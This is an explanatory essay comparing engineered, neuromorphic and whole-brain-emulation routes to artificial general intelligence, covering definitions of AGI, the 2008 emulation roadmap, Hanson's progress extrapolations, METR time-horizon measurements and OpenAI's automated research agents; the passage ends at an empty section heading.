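# Brain-based and engineered routes to artificial general intelligence: which is likely to arrive first

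## What are the routes to general intelligence, and how do they differ?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do most of the cognitive work people do, including learning to do new kinds. There are three broad proposals for building one. Engineers can write and train software without trying to copy the brain, which is how companies make today's chatbots. They can study the brain and build something new on the principles that seem to make it work. Or they can scan a brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer, which is called whole brain emulation or, in science fiction, uploading. Writers on the long-term risks of AI have argued for more than a decade about which will come first, because the routes may differ in how safe the resulting machines would be and how suddenly they would arrive.

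### A yardstick for general intelligence

In September 2026, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, presented the company's model GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of an "AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it, and that no test is generally accepted.

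There are many proposed definitions and tests of AGI. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) compares the recent claims with OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* requires only an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do on a computer, and finds Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. ARC Prize, a foundation that measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar puzzle games, scored Astra at 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with an adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that rival developers cannot use the adapter. ARC Prize added that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

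The most useful yardstick for comparing routes comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from about a century of ability tests, and adapts the tests to machines. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27. Its successor, GPT-5 (2025), scored 57, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, which is the capacity to keep learning from recent experience and retain the result. These totals are a year old and are a limited guide to the models of late 2026, but the scoring rule still matters. A system with full marks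 on nine abilities and none on the tenth gets 90 points and is not an AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also interprets the standard as requiring parity across all the abilities, so strength in some cannot make up for weakness in others.

Which route arrives first can depend on how general intelligence is defined. Suppose an engineered system does most paid work better than people do, without supervision, but cannot retain what it learned last week. The engineered route would have won by the definition in OpenAI's charter, but neither route would have won by the standard of the well-educated adult. A brain-based machine could still be first to meet that standard, since a faithful emulation of an educated adult would have that adult's memory along with all their other abilities. However, a single emulation might not meet the charter's definition. An emulated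 accountant would only match one human accountant, and would not outperform people at most kinds of work unless someone ran her faster than a biological brain or emulated many other specialists as well.

Using a well-educated adult as the standard for general intelligence has its own bias, because tests designed for human minds naturally suit a copy of one. Its advantage is that it is defined by abilities, which any kind of machine might have. Hendrycks and colleagues state that they are measuring human-level AI and leaving economic effects to others.

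### De novo, neuromorphic, emulated

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) divides the routes to general intelligence in a way that most of the later argument can use. Eth, then an applied physicist at Yale, wanted to compare the safety of the routes, so he had to say what each would need.

Eth uses "de novo" AGI to mean AGI built from the ground up, with programmers devising algorithms that yield intelligence. It requires computing hardware and AI research, and Eth thinks that sufficiently advanced forms of both would together be enough. He does not list neuroscience among the main requirements.

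To build neuromorphic AGI, researchers study the brain and adopt some key features of its architecture. This requires hardware and enough neuroscience to understand the general principles by which brains process information. That understanding can be incomplete, because where nobody knows how the brain does something, engineers can substitute their own algorithm that does the same job differently.

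In whole brain emulation, technicians scan a particular person's brain, translate the scan into a model, and run the model. This presumably needs more hardware than neuromorphic AGI, since the computer has to track much more biological detail. It also requires a detailed understanding of neuroscience, whereas neuromorphic AGI requires a conceptual one. Eth doubts that existing instruments can produce the scan, because electron microscopes show structure only in dead tissue, and MRI works on living brains but is far too coarse. He therefore adds a requirement for nanoscale probes, which do not yet exist, that could observe the chemistry inside living synapses (the junctions between neurons) across whole circuits.

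The distinction between conceptual and detailed knowledge goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They hypothesised that an emulator needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. In principle, someone could know all of this without understanding why the cortex is organised as it is or how its parts produce intelligence. They conceded that researchers would in practice need some functional understanding to know which data to collect and how to test the result. The contrast with neuromorphic AGI still holds, because a designer who wants to borrow the brain's principles has to know what they are.

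The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap distinguishes a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity, from an "individual" one, which also keeps most of the memories and skills of one particular brain. Eth puts the simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AGI and whole brain emulation. That seems right, because its builders would need realistic neurons and wiring but could pool data from many brains and would not have to recover anyone's memories. However, a generic brain would not yet meet the standard above, that of a well-educated adult, and somebody would presumably have to educate it.

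### Emulation and simulation

Many authors use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, but the difference is important when comparing routes to general intelligence. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any internal means. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the causal processes behind them, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

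Their example is a large language model (a neural network trained on text, like the one behind ChatGPT) trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the writing and can convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would find the memory trace or report that there was none. More training on the same diary would not remove this difference, because a diary contains far less information than is needed to specify the state of the brain that wrote it.

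The 2008 roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute expresses the same distinction in symbols. A system has an internal state x(t) and receives an input I. One rule updates the state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and another turns the state into output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model of the system has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. The model simulates the system if, starting from a matching state and given the same sequence of inputs, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the system if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

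A brain would probably fail this strict test as a target for emulation. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference between the model and the original grows until the two behave differently. The roadmap suggests that a weaker version may be possible, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then behave as that brain could have, though not as it actually did.

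AGI does not require emulation in any of these senses. A machine could pass every test in the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues without working like a brain. A perfect emulation of a roundworm would be a major scientific achievement, but it would only be as intelligent as a roundworm.

### What "neuromorphic" refers to

Researchers apply the word "neuromorphic" to chips, algorithms and whole minds. In the essay *Neuromorphic to me*, the computational neuroscientist White (2025) complains, with some justification, that it means something slightly different to everyone.

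Carver Mead of Caltech coined the word "neuromorphic" in the late 1980s for electronic circuits. Conventional chips use transistors as on-off switches, but *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) recounts that Mead wanted to compute directly with their continuous, analogue behaviour. His 1989 book describes silicon versions of the retina and the cochlea. *Introducing 'Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering'* (Indiveri, 2021) describes how the word came to include purely digital machines that run spiking neural networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses as most neurons do. Examples are IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014, with 4,096 cores simulating 256 neurons each, and Intel's Loihi. Materials scientists also adopted the word for memristive devices, which can store the strength of a connection in the same place where they compute with it. Finally, the word came to include learning methods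 in software that are biologically plausible and suit such hardware.

Attempts to define "neuromorphic" have disagreed. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) uses "neuromorphic computing" only for the hardware and "neuromorphic AI" for algorithms designed to run on it. Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, use a single term for both. Van Gerven (2025), in *Neuromorphic Intelligence*, describes the aim as replicating the brain's efficiency, flexibility and adaptability in artificial systems, which is closer to Eth's use of the word for an entire mind built on the brain's principles.

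"Neuromorphic" can describe a mind's design or the chip it runs on, and one does not require the other. Engineers might build a neuromorphic mind that runs on ordinary processors, or run a brain emulation on neuromorphic chips. The SpiNNaker machine, built with support from the EU's Human Brain Project, is designed to simulate very large numbers of spiking neurons in real time. Some chips are borderline cases. IBM's NorthPole uses some brain-inspired features to speed up conventional neural networks, but Kudithipudi and colleagues leave it off their chart of progress because neurons are not its core computing units. News of a larger or more energy-efficient neuromorphic chip is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that neuromorphic AGI is any nearer.

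### Where today's trained networks fall

Large language models belong on the de novo route, where Eth already placed machine learning, but his description of the route fits them only in part, because programmers do not devise the algorithms GPT-5 uses to answer a question about chemistry. They choose the training data, a training objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and an architecture, usually the transformer, a network design that can use the surrounding words when processing each word. An automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numerical weights until the network does well on the objective. The model's knowledge of chemistry is somewhere in those weights.

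The term "neural network" makes these systems sound more biological than they are. An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models of the brain on a set of scales running from pure simulation to full emulation. Typical artificial networks sit at the bottom for variety of cell types, because they have only one, and for time, because they don't represent it. White grants that attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, has analogues in biology, but thinks it derives only distantly from neuroscience and that computer scientists heavily reworked the ideas along the way. Max Schons, project lead of the emulation report, told the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, since they replicate some human behaviour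 with a different architecture. These models are the diary case on an enormous scale, because they learn from text written by millions of people but don't copy the wiring of their brains.

So the question whether a system is "designed or brain-like" runs two scales together. One is how much its builders copied from the brain. The other is how much they specified by hand. Some real systems, in rough order of copying:

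| System | Copied from the brain | Specified by hand | Source of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of 1997 | Nothing | Nearly everything: the search procedure and most of the rules for judging a position | Records of past games |
| GPT-5 | A loose idea of the neuron | Architecture and training objective | Training, mostly on human text |
| A spiking network on Intel's Loihi chip | Pulses, and learning rules that act locally at each connection | The neuron model, the learning rule and usually the layout | Training |
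| Human-scale brain simulations on supercomputers | Approximate size, and simplified neurons | The rules that generate the wiring | General findings from neuroscience |
| Whole-brain models of the fruit fly | The wiring of nearly all of about 140,000 neurons | The equations for how neurons fire | Microscope images of a fly's brain |

The placements are judgements, and the middle rows could move, since one spiking network may be far more biological than another. The human-scale simulations can seem more faithful to the brain than they are because of their size. No map of a whole human brain's connections exists, so their builders have to invent the wiring, whereas a fly model copies much more of its wiring from a real brain.

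Deep Blue and GPT-5 copy the brain to a similar degree but differ widely in how much of them people specified by hand. In the second respect, GPT-5 is closer to the fly emulation, since people wrote only a small part of either system. The rest came from training for GPT-5 and from microscope data for the fly, and the builders can run both systems without being able to explain them. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap accepted that an emulation's behaviour would emerge from low-level properties that the experimenters might not understand. Older comparisons of the routes tend to assume that the makers of an engineered mind know what they put into it, which is much truer of Deep Blue than of GPT-5.

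## Why might copying the brain be quicker than designing a mind?

Copying a brain sounds harder than writing a program, but for years some researchers considered it the more predictable project. Sandberg and Bostrom supplied most of the argument in their 2008 roadmap. The economist Robin Hanson added the claim that engineered AI was progressing very slowly. In outline:

1. The human brain is a physical system with general intelligence, so such systems are possible.
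2. An accurate enough model of the brain's parts and their interactions would have the brain's abilities, even if its builders did not understand how the whole produces them.
3. Most of the remaining work is in scanning, image analysis and computing, where researchers can measure progress and extrapolate it.
4. Engineering a mind takes ideas that nobody has yet and nobody can schedule, and the past record is slow.

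Therefore emulation could well arrive before engineered AGI.

Sandberg and Bostrom did not draw this conclusion, and named AI as a technology that might overtake emulation. Hanson went further in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which describes a world where emulations, or "ems", are the first machines with human-level intelligence. Large trained networks have since weakened some of these premises much more than others.

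### What the existence of brains proves

Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, calls the human brain an actual example of a generally intelligent system. He also mentions AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that would be superintelligent if it had a physically impossible amount of computing power. Because of that requirement, AIXI doesn't help anyone build a real system. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that general intelligence is possible with little power.

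The brain's existence proves that general intelligence is possible, but not that copying the brain is the easiest way to build it. The usual comparison is with flight. Birds were proof that something heavier than air could fly, and the Wright brothers learned about steering from the way birds twist their wings, but their aircraft used propellers and did not flap. Brain emulation would copy nature in much finer detail than a flapping machine would, more like rebuilding a pigeon cell by cell.

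One reply to the comparison with flight is that people sent messages by carrier pigeon for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, because they could use a bird's abilities without understanding them. An emulation would use a brain in the same way. However, pigeons reproduce without engineers' help, while the whole difficulty of emulation is copying the brain.

Flight may also be a misleading comparison because its principles are few. An aircraft needs lift, thrust and control, and nobody knows whether general intelligence depends on so few things. Trained networks write essays and solve hard mathematical problems using units that only very loosely resemble neurons, which is some evidence that engineers can do without much of the brain's machinery. It doesn't show that they can do without all of it, since GPT-5 still scored zero for long-term memory storage, an ability every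 healthy brain has.

### Understanding the parts but not the whole

Builders can copy the brain's parts without understanding the whole only if the particulars stop mattering below some level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation. Physicists can predict how light builds up in a laser without following individual atoms, but in a turbulent fluid the smallest motions affect the largest, so a model has to include motion at every scale. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain also lacks scale separation.

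In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most of the experts thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough to emulate a brain, on a scale of 11 levels that runs from abstract modules down to quantum interactions. Level 4 represents the firing of individual neurons and the changing state of their synapses. Level 5 adds ion channels, voltages and the state of the chemical systems that modulate neurons, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Two participants thought that early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, which describe protein complexes and where they sit inside the cell. These were educated guesses, and no experiment had settled the matter.

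The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that a connectome, the wiring diagram of a brain, would probably not be enough to reproduce a mind. A connectome omits serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that alter how neurons behave. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, such chemicals act on every neuron and synapse and can switch a whole circuit on or off. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing the wiring.

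Mandelbaum then argues that a copy of the wiring alone might want nothing. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. One theory of consciousness, which he considers unproven but still credible, holds that feeling depends on the brain's particular biology, which such a copy would lack. Many philosophers also hold that a belief is partly defined by how it combines with desires to produce action, so the copy might have no beliefs either. In that case, it would lack the mental representations that people reason with, and its makers would have what Mandelbaum calls "giant calculators" that they could neither control nor understand.

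This objection applies only partly to the roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom never proposed running a wiring diagram alone, and their levels 5 and 6 include the chemistry that Mandelbaum says is missing. Bostrom's 2014 description also combines the map with models of how each type of neuron works. Mandelbaum replies that finer detail requires more knowledge and more data, which removes the shortcut that made emulation attractive. This argument is stronger, but it concerns how soon emulation could arrive, not whether it could work. Researchers who included the chemistry would have to understand more kinds of parts, but they still would not need to understand how the whole brain works.

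The claim that a model without feelings would also lack intelligence is less convincing, and Mandelbaum grants in a footnote that an agent might be intelligent without believing or desiring anything. If a model reproduced the effects of dopamine on every neuron, it should also reproduce the behaviour of someone who wants to finish a job, whether or not it felt anything. Reproducing that behaviour would be enough for AGI, since most definitions of AGI are based on abilities.

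Trained networks have weakened the argument from this premise more than Mandelbaum has, though they do not show that the premise is false. The argument assumed that people copying a brain could succeed without understanding intelligence, while people designing a mind could not. In 2014 Bostrom described a mathematical, "top-down" path to AI that would probably require programmers to understand deeply what they were making. The companies that build language models took a different path, and they can run their systems without being able to explain them. Emulation is therefore no longer the only route that does not require a theory of the mind.

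### Milestones and insights

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation had a well-defined goal and seemed reachable by extrapolating current technology, whereas AI had no "clear metric" of its distance from success. They set out a ladder of achievements for emulation:

- an inventory of the brain's parts and a complete scan
- a database that combines the two
- a model with basic brain activity, such as sleeping and waking states
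- a model with the full range of human behaviour and learning
- a model of one recognisable individual

Progress is easy to measure on the lower rungs but harder to measure on the upper ones. The workshop's experts wanted scans with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, for example, and anyone can check how much brain tissue a laboratory has imaged at that resolution. But a team with a complete database might have no idea how much work remained before its model behaved like a waking brain. Researchers published the wiring of *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986. The worm shows that a finished map can be a long way from a finished emulation, though Mandelbaum exaggerates when he writes that scientists still have little idea what any of the connections do.

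Progress in AI can now be measured too. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project extrapolate from the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, and in 2026 they shortened their estimates of its doubling time from about 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. This does not measure the distance to AGI either. The AI researcher Ege Erdil said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that nobody can literally extrapolate any trend to the full automation of work. Researchers can therefore measure progress on both routes but don't know how much remains on either. The contrast that Sandberg and Bostrom drew between the routes in 2008 was fair at the time, but it has largely disappeared.

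The claim that engineering has to wait for unpredictable insights has also weakened, because much progress has come from larger training runs and many modest improvements. A reader's comment on *A Bear Case*, a sceptical essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a small example from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Without waiting for a single large idea, participants cut the training time by a factor of 15 with 21 separate innovations, which affected almost every part of the model. Some missing ability, such as lasting memory, may still need a large idea.

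### Hanson's extrapolation

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993 and returned to one of the field's conferences in 2012, after about two decades. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that his own area, probabilistic reasoning, had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in those 20 years, without noticeably speeding up. Other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance to its goal in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years, or 400 years at 5 percent and 200 years at 10 percent. Hanson concluded from this extrapolation that AI had at least a century to go, and perhaps many centuries. On that estimate, emulation could take decades and still arrive first. In 2014, according to Mandelbaum, Sandberg thought there was an even chance of emulation by 2064.

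Over the next five years Hanson put the same question to experts he met. He asked about each field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, so that nobody could pick out the areas that had since done well. These are some of the answers:

| Year | Expert | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | None noticeable |
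| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | Not given |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
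| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given |

The answers are very noisy. Faltings and Rossi work on closely related problems, but one placed the field beyond human level and the other placed it a tenth of the way there. The results also depend heavily on which experts are asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies Hanson's method to a larger 2016 survey of AI researchers and gets 36 years, compared with 372 for Hanson's own sample. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their subfield, the figure is 142. In the larger survey, 67 percent saw progress accelerating, compared with 44 percent of those who answered Hanson's question about acceleration.

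Progress accelerated, and later events have weakened Hanson's extrapolation more than any other support for emulation. At a constant pace, Cardie's 20 percent would have left language processing another 80 years from human level. Only 12 years after her answer, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues. Those tests don't measure the whole field, but the constant-pace projection was clearly wrong. Hanson had also treated the subfields as advancing separately, but one method, training large networks on large amounts of data, advanced many of them together.

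Hanson has changed his position less than this might suggest. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, he complained in *AI risk, again* that language models had "spooked a great many" people (Hanson, 2023). *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes his view that on past trends the next great speed-up of the world economy would come "sometime in the next few centuries". The segment list for his later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution includes one segment on reaching full human-level AI within 60 to 90 years, and another on why chess and routine benchmarks are poor predictors of AI's performance in the economy. The second point is his most serious defence, because a high test score does not show that an AI can do a job. Erdil notes that Hanson also likes to extrapolate from the share of the economy that AI has automated. That share is still very small,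 so this method also gives an estimate of centuries, but like the first, it is unreliable if the pace changes.

Around 2026, ten years after his book, Hanson was more modest about emulation's chances. He said in Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* that emulation was "not obviously" going to be the first kind of AI, though he still saw a substantial chance that it would be the first to reach human level. He had also come to fear that the world his book describes would arrive later than he had hoped.

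### What an engineer can leave out

An engineer designing a mind can ignore everything a brain has to do besides think. A brain has to grow from an embryo, live on what the blood delivers, fight infection and repair itself, and its neurons have to be living cells. Someone copying a brain first has to find out which details of a neuron serve thinking and which only keep it alive. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first emulations to need more detail than later ones because researchers would not yet know what they could safely omit. The first emulation might therefore be the most expensive to run, which would make it harder for emulation to arrive before engineered AI.

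AI engineers can also learn from their mistakes faster than emulation researchers. They can try a new training method on a small network and have a result within hours. If emulation researchers suspect that a model has failed because it lacks a certain receptor, they may have to prepare new tissue, image it, trace the neurons and rebuild the model, which can take months. The difference is smaller at the frontier of AI, where the largest training runs also take months and small experiments do not always predict their results. An emulation team could run software experiments too, but only after obtaining a good scan, while AI researchers can start today.

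Emulation faces a further problem even if the neuroscience goes well. An emulator needs good models of the brain's parts and also the wiring of a particular brain. If neuroscientists had the models, including the rules by which connections change with experience, engineers could build a network of such parts with roughly brain-like wiring and train it, without scanning anyone. Bostrom expected emulation efforts to lead to neuromorphic AI in this way before emulation itself succeeded. This shortcut depends on whether training can replace the wiring that a scan would have supplied. A newborn's brain suggests that it can, given the right starting structure, but nobody has a complete description of that structure. The success of trained networks makes the shortcut more plausible, since their useful connections come almost entirely from training.

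### Koene's hedge

The neuroscientist Randal Koene makes an argument for emulation that does not depend on AI progress having been slow. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicts AGI soon. Aschenbrenner measures progress in tenfold increases in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. He expected more than ten such increases in the 2020s, whereas Moore's law, the old trend in computer chips, used to bring 1 to 1.5 per decade. Much of this growth can happen only once, because spending cannot keep multiplying after a computing cluster costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion, engineers can specialise chips for AI only so far, and the supply of talented researchers is finite.

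Invented numbers can illustrate this effect on forecasts, which Aschenbrenner calls "this decade or bust". Suppose AGI needs somewhere between zero and 15 more factors of ten, with every value equally likely. If one decade adds ten factors, there is a two-thirds chance that AGI arrives in that decade. If the next decade adds only two, the chance that AGI arrives then is about 13 percent.

Koene considers the "bust", in which clusters reach that size and there is still no AGI. He argues that building even bigger ones would probably cost more than hiring human researchers to do the same work. Progress would then depend on new ideas, which may have to come from the brain. He wants the work to focus on whole brains because he thinks the missing idea may be how different algorithms, such as those for perception, planning and memory, work together. He also wants models built from detailed scans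 of actual circuits, so that scientists could follow a single thought process from beginning to end instead of inferring its causes from correlations.

This argument is reasonable as a hedge, and trained networks have not refuted it, because it applies only if their progress stalls. The forecasters' data from early 2026 showed no sign of a stall, although Aschenbrenner did not expect the slowdown until the early 2030s. The argument supports funding brain research more than it supports expecting emulation first, because a stall would remove emulation's main competitor without making brains any easier to scan. And if the research explains how the brain's algorithms work together, engineers could use that knowledge to build a neuromorphic machine long before anyone had a working copy of a brain.

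## How far has engineered AI come, and what does it still lack?

Koene's hedge is useful only if engineered AI stalls before it reaches general intelligence, and by November 2026 it had not stalled. The best systems could solve research-level mathematics problems and complete some software jobs that would take a programmer two working days. Developers were also using them to build their successors. But these systems were far less reliable on real work than on tests, and they still lacked some abilities that every healthy person has.

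### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit research group, measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can do would take a person. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a programmer 12 hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

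*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR cannot reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks, because finding a model's limit requires tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) had added more tasks in January, but within months they were no longer hard enough. The estimate for Opus 4.6 already ranged from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

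In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a 50% success threshold does not measure reliability, and he considers unreliability the main weakness of these systems. A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, does shrink quickly as the required rate rises. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model, released in late 2025, has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%.

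At a 95% success rate, METR's curve gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes. The curve is roughly P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. The two figures for Opus 4.5 make k about 0.58. The two-minute estimate is only a rough guide, because METR has too little data to confirm the curve at 95% success, but it does support Marcus's complaint.

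However, reliability is improving too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as giving Mythos Preview a horizon of about 4 hours at 80% success, close to Opus 4.5's horizon at 50% success a few months earlier. On these tasks, reliable performance seems to follow unreliable performance by months.

Marcus's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the chart covers software tasks, so it can't show that Mythos does most of what people can do in 16 hours. He doubts, for example, that it could watch a new two-hour film and sensibly discuss the plot. Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Real work often involves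 finding out what needs doing.

### Puzzles, proofs and clocks

Scores on two other tests have risen even faster. One is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize that come with no instructions, so players must discover both the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, it reported a best AI score of about 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

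FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, hard enough to occupy specialists. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best AI system solved about 5% of the original problems in July 2025. Epoch later corrected the set and cut it to 43 problems. Astra scored 97.6% on that version in September 2026, then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

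Models do much worse on some tasks that seem easier. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, a summary of Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reports that the best model scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 81.2% for human experts. But the best model at reading analogue clocks was right only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Another test asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. On a single run, 42 chose walking, apparently failing to account for the need to bring the car.

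The scientific results are more relevant to general intelligence than the clock results. Top systems scored below 20% at replicating astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, a test of answering research questions using scientific papers, the best system scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for experts with PhDs. These figures predate the autumn's models and may already be too low. But they show that a system can know more science than most scientists and still be bad at completing a piece of research.

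### AI that does AI research

AI research may be the most important test of engineered AI for judging which route will arrive first. A system that could do this research alone might invent whatever engineered AI still lacks before researchers have the scans they need to copy a brain.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company logged 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour, although agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI was aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

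The company's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finish real tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Performance depended heavily on the kind of work, as the figures from OpenAI and from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* show:

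| Kind of work at OpenAI | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The categories overlap, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain the whole rise. Still, these are some of the best data on real work. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours. Five months earlier, METR had estimated one model's horizon at 16 hours or more on its own test.

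Naam makes the same comparison at 80% success. He finds that agents reach that level only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 to 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times programmers who are generally skilled but new to the project, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten still leaves a gap of three or four times, presumably because real work is messier. Naam also argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, but five months is a short period, and the tasks that researchers delegated were changing throughout it.

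People still come up with most of the good ideas in AI research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) describes OpenAI's interviews with its staff. The researchers responsible for GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea. Some of them developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Some complained that the agents lacked "research taste", but one had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

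In two outside experiments, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, but the combination of competent engineering and poor research matches what OpenAI's staff describe.

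The other experiment measured the difference in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR used the public contest in which entrants try to train a small language model as fast as possible. People need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six models each started from a highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000 per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

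### Has AI already sped up AI?

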